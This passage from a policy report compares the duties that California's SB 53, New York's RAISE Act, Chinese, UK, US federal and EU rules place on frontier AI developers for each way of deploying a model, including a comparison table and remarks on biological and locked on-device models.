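California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

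To "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for use, modification or copying, so an API and a download both count. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer that lets a few security partners test a model might therefore not have to publish the report yet, but one that lets defenders use it in their daily work probably would.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU AI Act about models that stay inside the company. As Pistillo notes, large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state cannot use SB 53 to block a release, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or its own published framework.

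New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large frontier developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law sets up a system in which officials approve API access to a model but refuse to allow downloads of it.

Biological models fall outside California's SB 53 because they use too little training compute. The largest ESM3 model took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, a hundredth of the law's threshold. Federal law could also displace the state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

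### China: duties on the service

China's main binding rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to companies that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to that public.

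The authorities can therefore keep a chatbot off the Chinese market without deciding whether its developer may publish the weights. The measures contain no separate approval process for downloadable weights and little about foreigners who run a Chinese model on their own machines.

Guidance on open models is more specific but not binding. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), drawn up under China's internet regulator, warns that flaws in a published model can spread to whatever people build on it, and that criminals can adapt such models. It also treats the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk.

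China can restrict foreign access through its list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. The list has included some AI techniques since 2020, and officials could add more. This control would be useful against the sale of an unpublished model, but much less useful for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are already public.

### United Kingdom: voluntary testing

The United Kingdom has no statute written for frontier models. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. The AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no legal power to license, delay or withdraw one. Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5 while the institute was still testing the model's safeguards.

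General laws still apply. British export controls can require a licence to send software or technology abroad, including electronically, when the sender knows it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction. These controls could stop a deliberate transfer to a weapons programme, but they are badly suited to public downloads, where the developer doesn't know who the recipients are.

### Duties by configuration

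The table covers general-purpose models large enough for the laws to apply.

| Configuration | EU AI Act | US federal law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Unsettled | Voluntary testing for cyber capability | Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk |
| Closed API | Model duties; the Commission can restrict or withdraw | No standing approval; Commerce claimed a licensing power in June 2026 | Public report at deployment |
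| Gated hosting | Same duties; vetting can count as a safeguard | As for a closed API; Commerce approved named users of Mythos 5 | Public report, unless access is mainly for evaluation |
| Gated download | Same duties; recall depends on the recipients | Sending weights abroad may need a licence | As for gated hosting |
| Open-weight release | Less documentation unless the model has systemic risk; recall can't reach private copies | No ban; published software is generally outside export rules | Public report at deployment |
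| On-device deployment | Model duties, plus system duties that depend on the use | No specific rule for locked models | Public report at deployment |

None of these laws bars the open release of any class of biological AI models. Some criminal laws could apply to individuals. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the information to commit a violent crime. A scientist who publishes a risky model in good faith has no such intent. The frameworks from NTI and from Bloomfield and colleagues are voluntary unless a funder or employer requires them.

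Locked models are the other configuration lawmakers have largely overlooked. No rule in the table sets how long a lock must last, requires a licence that expires, or makes the vendor report an extraction that nobody has yet used to cause harm. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. A regulator could use it against a phone maker that failed to fix a known vulnerability.
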